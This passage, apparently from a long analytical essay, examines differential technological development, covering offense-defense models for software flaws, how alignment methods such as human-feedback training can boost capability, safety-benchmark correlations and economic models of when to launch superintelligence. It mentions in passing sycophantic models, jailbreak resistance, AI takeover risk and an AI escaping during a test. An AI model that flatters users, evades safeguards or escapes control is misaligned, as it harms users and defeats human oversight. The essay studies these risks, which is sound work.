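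Computing power is the main part of AI development that governments can control, because they can restrict the supply of chips, as they do with the materials for nuclear weapons. But AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Algorithms and finished models can also cross borders as easily as encryption software did. Governments therefore have a better chance of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, as the pacing proposals of 2026 would do, than of withdrawing a capability that has already spread.

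Restraint may also have to meet a higher standard for AI than for nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons have kept the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, which most people would consider a success. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, nine uncontrolled systems would be a disaster, and restraint alone may not be enough. The theory of directed technical change implies that a safer design that could do the same work as current systems should get strong support early, before current systems get too far ahead. Safety methods that developers add to any system would need continuing support.

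Synthetic biology is closer to the cheap, easily hidden technologies that governments have found hardest to ban. A small laboratory can do dangerous work, and AI and automated equipment may reduce the skill required. But very few people want an engineered pathogen, and most biologists depend on grants, employers and ethical approval. Funders can therefore slow openly conducted research on making viruses more dangerous. However, a state may ignore the norms its scientists publicly accept, as the Soviet Union did with its secret biological weapons programme.

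Biologists also have good opportunities to speed up the development of protections. Vaccine developers can build on existing methods, and Safe Genes, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has worked on ways to block or reverse gene editing. Companies that screen DNA orders are a useful point of enforcement because many researchers buy from them. That advantage will shrink as laboratories buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, unless manufacturers build screening into these machines before the machines become common.

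## Can protective technologies be identified in advance?

A funder who can speed up a technology still has to choose the right one. Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort new technologies into protective and dangerous ones reliably enough to guide policy. He accepts that some existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering, are easy to classify. But the purpose of differential technological development is to judge the long-run effects of new technologies, which he often finds very complicated. Because funders are already spending money based on the category, he asks whether it is defined well enough to be useful.

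### Five technologies that could go either way

Nielsen noticed that well-informed people call the same technology "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive. He gives five examples.

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and let a country retaliate. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter other countries from ever using theirs. Nielsen thinks the force's effect depends on the owner's institutions, military doctrine and relations with other countries, and on how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first.

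Many analysts thought President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme would make nuclear war more likely, even though a missile shield sounds purely defensive. Suppose a rival has 1,000 missiles and the shield stops 90 percent of incoming missiles. In a full attack, 100 missiles get through. If the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, only 10 of the remaining 100 get through. The shield is therefore most useful to a country that attacks first, and a frightened rival may act rashly. A shield against a single missile fired by accident would cause much less alarm.

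Some people expect brain-computer interfaces to improve human thinking enough for people to keep up with superintelligent AI. The interfaces could also let a company, a government or a hacker influence what people think. Nielsen would want to know who owns the system, how centralised and secure it is, and whether open-source versions exist. The argument that these interfaces are protective also assumes that powerful AI exists.

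Vaccines are much easier to classify, and Nielsen counts them as protective on balance. But a government can use a vaccine as a weapon by denying it to some group. An army that had both an engineered virus and the only vaccine could release the virus at little risk to itself. There are accounts of invaders deliberately infecting native populations with smallpox because the invaders themselves had considerable immunity.

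Geoengineering could protect people from climate change, but Bostrom warned against forms of it that would let one person drastically alter the climate. Nielsen cites the climate scientist Alan Robock, who has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and so threaten the food supply of a large part of the world's population. Whether geoengineering is protective depends largely on who decides how far to cool the planet, and on whether the countries that would suffer can object.

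In each case the effect can change while the device stays the same. Convergence Analysis points out more generally that later technologies can alter how dangerous an earlier one is, so even a correct judgement may go out of date. Still, Nielsen chose hard cases. Two of the five concern nuclear deterrence, where, unlike with air filters, almost any change in one side's defences affects the other side's plans.

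### When foresight works

In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet researcher, worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. According to Sandberg, American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project. Inventors can also misjudge the effects of their own work. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim answered that it would make war impossible.

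We cannot estimate an error rate from these stories, because such failures are memorable and nobody keeps a list of the harmless papers that censors were right to pass. Sandberg concludes that foresight is often unreliable but easier under some conditions.

A technology's risks are easier to foresee when they follow from one of its defining features. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive long before anyone built one. Experiments that make a dangerous virus spread more easily carry an obvious risk of accidents and misuse. Risks are also easier to foresee when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from what they have already seen. The falling cost of reading DNA, for example, suggests that it will become almost impossible to keep one's genome private. Slow or uneven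 diffusion also lets people observe a technology's effects in some places before it reaches others, as happened with cars. But by then the technology is already in use, so this helps people correct mistakes more than avoid them.

The Ufimtsev case doesn't fit these conditions well, because hiding from radar is obviously useful in war. The officials may have understood the use of such a surface but doubted that anyone could make one. If so, they misjudged feasibility, and a funder can make the same mistake about a protective technology.

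Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson asked when a technology can solve a social problem. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presents their three rules as a guide for policymakers deciding where to invest. In Sandberg's summary, the technology should embody most of the link between cause and effect, people should be able to judge the result by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research should improve an existing standard technical core.

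Sarewitz and Nelson compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both extensively, but their work has led to far more useful innovation in vaccination, according to the blog post *Three rules for technological fixes*. A vaccine acts mostly inside the body, whoever gives the injection, and doctors can judge its effect by counting later cases of the disease. The success of a teaching method depends much more on the teacher, the school and the child.

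Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules as a formal screen within a wider process of choosing between technologies. The wider process is necessary because the rules test whether a technology will do its job, not whether that job makes people safer. A missile shield that reliably destroyed warheads might pass all three rules and still make a first strike more likely.

### Tools that favour attackers first and defenders later

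A technology's effect can also depend on how much of it both sides have. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares defence to building a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little, because the attacker can go through the gap. Doubling its length can therefore make it much more than twice as effective.

They apply the same reasoning to software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives AI that finds software flaws as an example of a capability that could strengthen both attack and defence, so calling it protective or dangerous settles little. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program contains *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If attackers put in effort *A* and defenders put in effort *D*, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

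*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

as long as neither effort exceeds *N*. With ten flaws and equal effort *x* on each side, this comes to *x*(10 − *x*)/10. The middle column of the table gives the results. The right-hand column changes the model by assuming that defenders repair only a quarter of the flaws they find.

| Effort on each side | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix a quarter |
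|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, defenders have already found most of what attackers find, and further searching favours defence. A better search tool can therefore make people less safe for some years and safer afterwards, even if both sides always have equally good tools.

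The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If programmers keep writing flawed code, defenders may never catch up. But if both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider automation's short-term effect uncertain. In the long term, they expect it to favour defence decisively if defenders can find the large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

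In the version of the model with incomplete repairs, more searching by both sides comes to favour defence only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. Under Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the reported open-source flaws by November 2026. A funder who wants better search tools to be protective may have to pay for repairs first.

Not every defence improves with scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together make scaling up favour attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders must win wherever they have full coverage, they must be able to cover every point of attack, attackers must be able to exploit gaps until then, and the overall attack must fail if it fails at every point. Missile defence for a warship probably fails the second condition, because densely packed defensive missiles would interfere with one another. If each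 defensive missile has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, and each missile that gets past has a 50 percent chance of hitting the ship, then one missile hits on average when both sides fire ten, and ten hit when both fire a hundred. Drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to later work, so their analysis does not settle whether defence improves with scale in biology, where Barnett and Scher think attack has the clearest advantage.

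### AI safety research as the hard case

Work on making AI safe seems protective by definition, but Nielsen thinks some of it has plausibly brought superintelligence closer and may have done harm. He still calls successful alignment work an example of differential technological development.

The best-known example is training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent. A company starts with a model that has learned to continue text. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from the model, and the company trains a second model to predict their choices. It then trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. As a safety method, this lets developers teach behaviour they can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as refusing a dangerous request without refusing harmless ones.

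The same comparisons reward answers that are correct, clear and relevant. Ren, Basart and colleagues explain in *Safetywashing* (2024) that a system aligned with human preferences may avoid hazardous behaviour but may also be far more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that only continues text, and OpenAI used this kind of training for ChatGPT.

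Safety work may again speed up capability as systems become more advanced. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may hold back capability, because companies can make little use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. Solving those difficulties would then allow faster progress. Suppose a new method lowers the risk from powerful AI by 2 percentage points but brings such AI forward by a year, and that other research would have lowered the risk by 3 points in that year. The method would raise the risk by 1 point overall, even though it worked as intended.

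Alignment methods also resemble Nielsen's other cases because their effect depends on who uses them. A method that makes a model obey its developer more precisely is useful to a developer with bad intentions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may therefore raise the risk of catastrophic misuse while lowering the risk that AI takes control. It proposes looking for safety methods that do not give anyone such fine control over a system's behaviour. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that alignment methods can be used for censorship. Neither paper argues for stopping alignment research, and the second points out that models without safeguards can help criminals and terrorists.

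Other safety work protects people only in combination with something else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, as Carlsmith does, that evaluating risks is much less useful when developers cannot hold back. If the government later gained the power to delay a dangerous model, the same evaluations would become much more valuable.

### What AI safety tests measure

Ren and colleagues tried to separate safety from capability with data. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capability score. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on the test. A correlation of 100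 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. They regarded anything below 40 percent as low. Some of their results follow, with every test scored so that higher is safer.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
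| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests in the study closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A test's label can also mislead. On the two ethics tests in the table, more capable models knew more about right and wrong but were also more inclined to flatter the user.

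Even two measures of the same property can give different results. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns 70 percent confidence to its answers. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with the accuracy of language models, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A developer could therefore improve the Brier score by making a model more accurate without making it better calibrated.

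Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow, since larger models will probably solve the rest. This is sensible advice about where extra money makes a difference, but the correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability can't show what a particular method does. A method might improve resistance to jailbreaks, which has a low correlation with capability, and also make the model more capable. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that recorded only random noise would have one too.

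The models in the study, such as Llama 3, are now old, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, complicates the result. The correlation between capability and the measure of misalignment was −0.45 for the original 21 models but only −0.16 once the audit covered 40. Among models from the same organisation, it averaged close to zero. Models from different organisations differed in safety even when they had similar scores on knowledge and science tests, so developers' choices seem to matter a good deal. One older jailbreak test was no longer informative because half of the 22 models refused every request.

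*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, also found a weak link between capability and safety. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. The two Gemini upgrades in the comparison each raised capability by about 0.6 points and safety by at most 0.11 points.

These results weaken the idea that safety simply comes with capability, but they do not overturn the 2024 study because they use different tests. They also leave funders without a single measure of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, while tests meant to measure the same safety concept do not. A method that improves one safety score may therefore not improve another with the same name. *Measuring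 AI R&D Automation* cites the difficulty of measuring safety as a reason AI may speed up capability research more than safety research.

### Tests for a funder

A funder can find out where this uncertainty lies before paying, but can't remove it. The questions below combine Sandberg's conditions with the problems in Nielsen's cases and the AI research.

| Question about the project | Good sign | Example of a problem |
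|---|---|---|
| Who could use it to hurt somebody? | It offers little to an attacker | A vaccine that only one army has |
| What else must exist before it protects anyone? | The rest is already in place | A tool that finds flaws nobody has time to fix |
| How directly does it act on the cause of harm? | It works whatever other people do | A shield that makes a rival more nervous |
| Can supporters and critics agree on a measure of success? | They choose it before the work begins | An implant meant to improve thinking |
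| Would it arrive anyway? | The field is neglected or unglamorous | A truthfulness score that rises with model size |
| Does it help when only partly deployed? | Each additional unit protects somebody | A search that finds half of the flaws |

For AI projects, Ren and colleagues want anyone who introduces a safety test to report its correlation with capability. A funder could also ask how much of a project's safety improvement to expect from greater capability alone. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 0.8 points on a safety test. If a new training method adds 10 points to both scores, the extra capability accounts for 8 of the expected safety points, and only the other 2 are progress in safety relative to capability. If the method adds 10 points of safety and none of capability, all 10 count as progress. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that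 technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious users, and a funder could require the same in a grant application.

Nielsen advises getting independent assessments from varied sources and repeating them regularly. The benefit can be large when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose 60 of 100 proposals are protective and 40 are harmful, a reviewer judges each correctly 80 percent of the time, and a harmful project does ten times as much damage as a protective one does good. One reviewer would approve 48 protective projects and 8 harmful ones, for a net loss equal to the value of 32 protective projects. If two independent reviewers had to agree, they would approve about 38 protective projects and fewer than 2 harmful ones, for a net gain of about 22. Requiring agreement therefore suits projects that could do serious harm, while Sandberg's preference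 for letting any one funder go ahead suits those whose failure would only waste money. But a second reviewer adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes, so at least one should come from outside the field.

Funders can also use the answers to set the terms of a grant. A funder could require a vaccine developer to license the vaccine to every country, or fund a tool that finds software flaws only if it also funds a team to write patches. For brain-computer interfaces, Nielsen thinks choices made now may largely determine who controls the technology later. A funder could therefore require an open design and outside security tests, and make the next payment depend on a new review.

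## Does faster progress raise or lower total risk?

Many policies speed up or slow down technology in general, not just technologies judged protective or dangerous. A larger science budget, for example, may bring both vaccines and engineered pathogens sooner. Faster progress can shorten exposure to existing dangers, but it also leaves less time to prepare for new ones. Economists and philosophers have modeled this tradeoff, and their answers differ mainly because they count different losses and make different assumptions about how people respond to danger.

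### The best delay before a dangerous step

Take a single dangerous transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and assume that a society that survives it is safe afterwards. While the society waits, it faces a constant state risk of *h* a year. The step risk, *p*(*T*), falls as the preparation time *T* gets longer. The chance of surviving both is

e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*))

and the delay that makes this chance highest satisfies

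−*p*′(*T*) / (1 − *p*(*T*)) = *h*

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of surviving the transition if preparation lasts a little longer. The right side is the risk of a catastrophe during that extra time. Waiting lowers total risk as long as the left side is larger.

Suppose the step risk is 10 percent now and falls with a delay of *T* years as *p*(*T*) = 0.10 × e^(−*T*/20), which halves it about every 14 years. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 33 years, which cuts the total risk from 10 percent to about 5 percent. Waiting a century would bring the total back to 9.6 percent. If the state risk is 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, and waiting 33 years would raise the total risk to almost 30 percent. Delay can lower the total risk only if the state risk is below about 0.56 percent a year.

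In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the same two kinds of risk. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even larger gambles. Sharing safety methods with them might then increase the danger by persuading them to deploy AGI.

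McAleese estimated the quantities for this calculation. He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, he put the state risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003 percent a year. With these numbers, waiting would raise total risk only if the state risk exceeded 2 percent a year at the start, or 1 percent a year towards the end of the fifty years that alignment would take.

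The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delaying superintelligence. McAleese calculated from Ord's figures that engineered pandemics and other technological dangers besides AI carry a risk of about 8 percent this century. Spread evenly, this is less than 0.1 percent a year, which is too little to overturn the case for delay. But if most of the danger fell within five years, the risk would exceed 1.5 percent a year, and it might be better to have a safe superintelligence before that period.

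McAleese suggests that accelerating AI might lower total risk if the dangers from other technologies are larger than the risk from AI, or growing. But comparing total risks is not enough, because the best delay depends on how much each risk changes during another year of waiting. It also depends heavily on his guess about how much alignment research reduces AI risk. If a year of research lowered that risk by only 0.05 percentage points, even a danger from other technologies spread evenly over time would cancel nearly all the benefit of waiting.

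### Growth that pays for safety

So far the state risk has stayed constant, but technology and wealth may change it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which each level of technology, *A*, carries its own yearly risk, δ(*A*). If technology advances through that level at speed *v*(*A*), the cumulative risk is

∫ δ(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*

The risk at each level of technology is the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there. A society that moves twice as fast spends half as long at every level and faces half the cumulative risk, even if the yearly risk rises sooner.

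In this model, stopping progress eventually leads to a catastrophe, because the yearly risk stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of those dangers would presumably cause a catastrophe.

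The benefit of speed depends on reaching a safe future. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is certain at any pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for hope is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their second model, a government decides what share of its potential consumption, *x*, people may enjoy. They give up the rest to pay for protection, or because the government bans something profitable but dangerous. The yearly risk is

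δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *k* sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much technology adds to the risk, and β measures how much sacrifice reduces it. They assume that β is larger than α, so that a society could lower its risk by keeping consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

A poor society values extra consumption highly and has a less valuable future to protect, so the government at first gives up no consumption for safety, and the risk rises as technology advances. Once the society is richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the government gives up more consumption for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve that some economists expect pollution to follow as countries grow richer. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.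 The prospect of a richer future can also lead the government to protect people more now.

This works only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. Economists measure how quickly with a number called γ. Doubling somebody's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to them by half when γ is 1, and to about 35 percent of what it was when γ is 1.5. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people never give up enough consumption for the risk to fall quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from economic research.

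Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation begins in 1949, when they think a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The yearly risk of a man-made existential catastrophe reaches 0.1 percent today and peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, while halving the yearly risk for the next twenty years would raise it by about 0.8 points. They chose some of the values to produce today's assumed risk and a peak in the near future, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict when the danger will fall.

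Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites the growing share of research and of total spending that goes to health, and a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations. But people who pay for health care get much of the benefit themselves, whereas protection against extinction is a public good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think total spending that reduces this risk is much higher, since other safety spending also helps. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far less about these risks than even conventional economics would justify.

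### Conditions that reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when everything that affects risk speeds up, and it can fail if only some things do. They give an example in which risk rises with technology but falls as safety improves on a fixed schedule, in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years. The fixed schedule might represent clinical trials or treaty negotiations. If technology grows like the square root of time, the danger shrinks fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever, but if it grows like time to the power 1.5, the danger shrinks too slowly and a catastrophe is certain.

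Faster progress may also not help if the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with old ones. If an experiment is just as risky however many others run at the same time, the pace doesn't affect the total risk, as in the earlier example with two technologies. If simultaneous experiments make one another more dangerous, for instance because inspectors cannot keep up, doubling the pace raises the total. Doubling the pace lowers the total if the yearly risk less than doubles.

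State risk and the risk from experiments can occur together. Suppose humanity needs another fifty years of progress at today's pace to become safe. Experiments carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year at that pace, and this annual risk rises with the square of the pace. The table gives the total risk for two levels of state risk.

| Pace of progress | Total risk if state risk is 0.1% a year | Total risk if state risk is 0.4% a year |
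|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 11.8% | 34.6% |
| Today's | 9.5% | 22.1% |
| Twice today's | 11.8% | 18.1% |
| Four times today's | 19.1% | 22.1% |

The safest pace is today's in the first case and twice today's in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite when crowding makes experiments more dangerous, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". Permanent stagnation therefore can't be the safest policy in their model, but slowing down from today's pace could be.

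A good government could make fast experimentation safer. In the 2024 version, once the government has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk unless the yearly danger rises very steeply with the pace (faster than its fifth power, with the values from the simulation). But the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that other plausible models would probably not give the same result.

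They also assume that the government chooses its safety policy well, or eventually will. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about an early draft, objected that countries that fear conquest may spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are. Growth would then give each country more money for the arms race. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result. Rivalry between states might be such a failure, because no single government decides how much risk the world takes.

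According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The newer model addresses this by making technology itself dangerous, but it still assumes that giving up enough consumption can offset the danger. If β were no larger than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall towards zero, and changing the pace of growth would not prevent it.

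### Science in a more dangerous age

Clancy's model includes both the ordinary benefits of science and the catastrophes it might cause. He studied whether a donor should make scientific institutions more effective if faster science might also help terrorists engineer viruses. From the historical effects of science on income and health, he estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The comparison is with a middle-income American, so it does not show that spending on science does more good than helping the very poor.

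He then assumes that new biological capabilities will at some point suddenly increase the yearly risk of a disaster. As long as civilisation itself is not at risk, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms if the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 percent of the population a year, or about 12 million people in a world of 8 billion.

Clancy took his forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants, about half of them specialists and the rest superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. After discussing the evidence, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median specialist gave about 10 percent. Clancy finds that the forecasts imply yearly deaths well below his break-even level, so on this measure faster science is worthwhile.

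Extinction changes the calculation because it would also prevent future generations from existing. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, if the specialists are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, the donor should not speed up science. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth an enormous amount to justify not speeding it up. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their success with short-term forecasts is limited evidence that they can judge the risk of an event that has never happened.

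Faster science might also help defenders, if small groups of attackers depend on knowledge that leading scientists had years earlier. Suppose small groups trail the frontier by *T* years and technology improves by a fraction *g* each year. Let *s* measure how useful a given level of technology is for defence, and *o* how useful it is for attack. The ratio of defensive to offensive capability is then

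(*s* / *o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

A 20-year lag is a greater disadvantage when technology grows faster. If technology is equally useful for both and small groups are 20 years behind, the ratio is 1.49 at 2 percent annual growth and 2.19 at 4 percent.

AI could reduce this advantage by giving small groups skills they would otherwise lack. If it supplies a share *x* of the capabilities that separate them from the frontier, the ratio becomes

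(*s* / *o*) / ((1 − *x*) × (1 + *g*)^(−*T*) + *x*)

If AI supplied half of the missing capabilities, the ratio would be 1.20 at 2 percent growth and 1.37 at 4 percent. If it supplied all of them, the ratio would be *s* / *o* at any growth rate.

Clancy's argument therefore depends on small groups staying behind the frontier. If the same changes that doubled growth from 2 to 4 percent also cut the lag from 20 years to 10, the ratio would be 1.48, slightly lower than before. The argument also depends on defenders having the frontier technology to themselves, which they do not if the attacker is a powerful state.

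His estimates concern science in universities and public institutes. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself, partly because AI companies do most of the frontier work, so his figure of 70 is of little use in judging whether faster AI development is worthwhile.

### Extinction risk and gradual adoption

In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones considered how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. He found that the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (summarised in Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*).

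A simplified version shows why. Assume that stopping the AI removes its risk and preserves the wealth it has created, and ignore any preference for earlier benefits. Society should then keep running the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the AI produces 10 percent growth a year and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should stop when that value reaches 10. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about 5 for the United States in 2019.

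If γ is 1, the value reaches 10 after fifty years, with a total extinction risk of 39 percent. If γ is 2, it reaches 10 after about six years, with a total risk of about 6 percent. The society with the higher γ is less willing to gamble because it gains less from becoming richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a high γ makes growth safer because people spend more on protection, but here it is a reason to stop the risky growth early.

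Slowing AI development and stopping it also have different effects in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that, in this model, the total risk on the way to a given level of technology is the same at any speed. A society that slows down but later reaches the same level is therefore no safer, unless it uses the extra time to make AI safer. Otherwise, it would have to stop at a lower level to reduce the risk. Bostrom reports that if AI also prevents deaths from disease, Jones's model implies that society should accept a much larger total risk, since longer lives may remain valuable to people who have little use for more consumption.

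In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, and in which industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. They find that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as evidence of safety accumulates. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

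Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology has a hidden flaw. Using it in offices for a year would bring $10 billion in benefits, but the flaw would cause $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, less than the benefit, so offices should adopt it now. If power companies would get the same benefit but the flaw would cause $500 billion in damage, they should wait until evidence brings the chance of a flaw below 2 percent. The case for waiting is weaker if people can easily reverse adoption, or if they can learn about the flaw only by using the technology. Waiting helps only if the danger comes from use, since slow adoption would not stop an AI system from escaping during a test.

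### Superintelligence for people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded, it could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

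That threshold compares launching now with never launching. When people can also wait for safety research, Bostrom reaches a more cautious result. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (2.5 percent), *m*₁ the risk afterwards (about 0.07 percent), *p*₀ the initial risk of catastrophe, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that risk. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

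or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent of its current level each year, people should wait until it has fallen to about 19 percent. The calculation resembles the earlier condition for the best delay, but the cost of waiting now includes ordinary deaths from disease and old age. At 2.5 percent a year, they are a far greater cost than the 0.003 percent state risk in McAleese's estimate.

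*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how other assumptions change the best delay when research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
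| Life afterwards is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With an initial risk of 50 percent and every year counting equally, the best delay before launch is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. At 10 percent a year they should wait 9.4 years, but at 90 percent they need only 1.7 years, because most of the danger is gone by then. If they also discount later years by 3 percent, the best delay when research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year becomes 29 years. Pessimism about safety research can therefore support either an immediate launch or a long wait, depending on how much distant years count.

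The length of life after superintelligence matters even more. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to life expectancy, the risk must be below 33 percent, instead of 97 percent, for launching now to be better than never launching. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula then rises from 8 months to almost 11 years. A breakthrough against ageing that came without superintelligence would also make waiting more attractive. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline were about to slow by 90 percent, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a 10-year delay does today.

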